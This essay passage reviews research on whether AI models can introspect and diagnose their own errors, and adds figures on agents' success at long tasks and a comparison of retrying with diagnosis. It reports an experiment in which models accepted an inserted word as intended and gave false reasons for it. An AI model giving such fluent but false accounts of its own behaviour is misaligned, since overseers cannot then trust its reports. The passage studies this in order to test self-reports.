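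Other experiments suggest that models have some access to their own workings. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. Each model predicted its own answers better than a different model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options, such as flats, by applying particular weights to their features, without telling it the weights. The model could still report them fairly accurately, and further training made its reports more accurate.

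In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern for a concept directly into models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions, and hardly ever reported one when nothing had been inserted. In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the matching concept into their earlier activity, they more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. Their answers apparently drew on their earlier activity, which is a kind of introspection, but the reasons they gave were still false.

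All of these models are at least a year old, and newer models' self-reports may be more accurate. But the older results show that an explanation's fluency is not evidence that it is correct. It is better to treat an agent's account of its mistake as a hypothesis and test it by replay. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asks a model whether the run could have succeeded without a particular error. This takes much less compute than a replay, but the answer depends on the model's own prediction of what would have happened.

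### What long unaided work shows

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that leading models, such as OpenAI's o3, could complete about half of the software tasks that take people around 110 minutes. Finishing a task that long usually requires correcting errors along the way, so success on longer tasks is indirect evidence of self-correction.

More recent figures come from real research work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished tasks for its researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

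| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, so better agents need not explain all of the increase.

An agent can reach this level of success without diagnosing its errors, using only the first of the four steps. Suppose it has a 15 percent chance of completing a task on each attempt and a test that reliably recognises success. If the attempts are independent, it will succeed within four attempts 48 percent of the time (1 − 0.85⁴), even if it learns nothing from its failures.

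Retrying works badly when the same misunderstanding causes every failure. In the back-office experiment, restarting a worker from a random step with its original action succeeded 28 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent after Grok 4.7's repairs. Restarting from a random step often gives the worker another chance to avoid a mistake it made later. At the steps Grok 4.7 chose, repeating the original action succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. But Canale and Soulis selected failures that tended to recur, so retrying would probably do better on an ordinary mix of tasks.

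OpenAI's results for different kinds of work don't settle the question. Its agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, and 25 percent of the time at writing code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring mostly involves noticing problems. But code is usually easy to test, so if retrying against tests were enough, one might expect the agents to do better at the second task.

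Some individual cases also look like diagnosis. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which Claude found why a data pipeline had broken, repaired it, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The article also reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised their agents' research judgement.

Research judgement matters most when an agent has no test to check whether it is on the right track. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents have progressed on tasks where success is easy to verify, whereas open-ended research requires testing hypotheses and backtracking. If an experiment gives a disappointing result, the idea may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or the measurement may be too noisy. Each problem calls for a different next step, and rerunning the experiment can rule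 out only the noise.

Researchers could measure how much agents rely on diagnosis by giving them the same number of attempts at a task with and without a record of their earlier failures. Agents that only retry would do equally well either way, while agents that learn why they failed should do better with the record, with the largest gains on tasks where blind retries keep failing in the same way.
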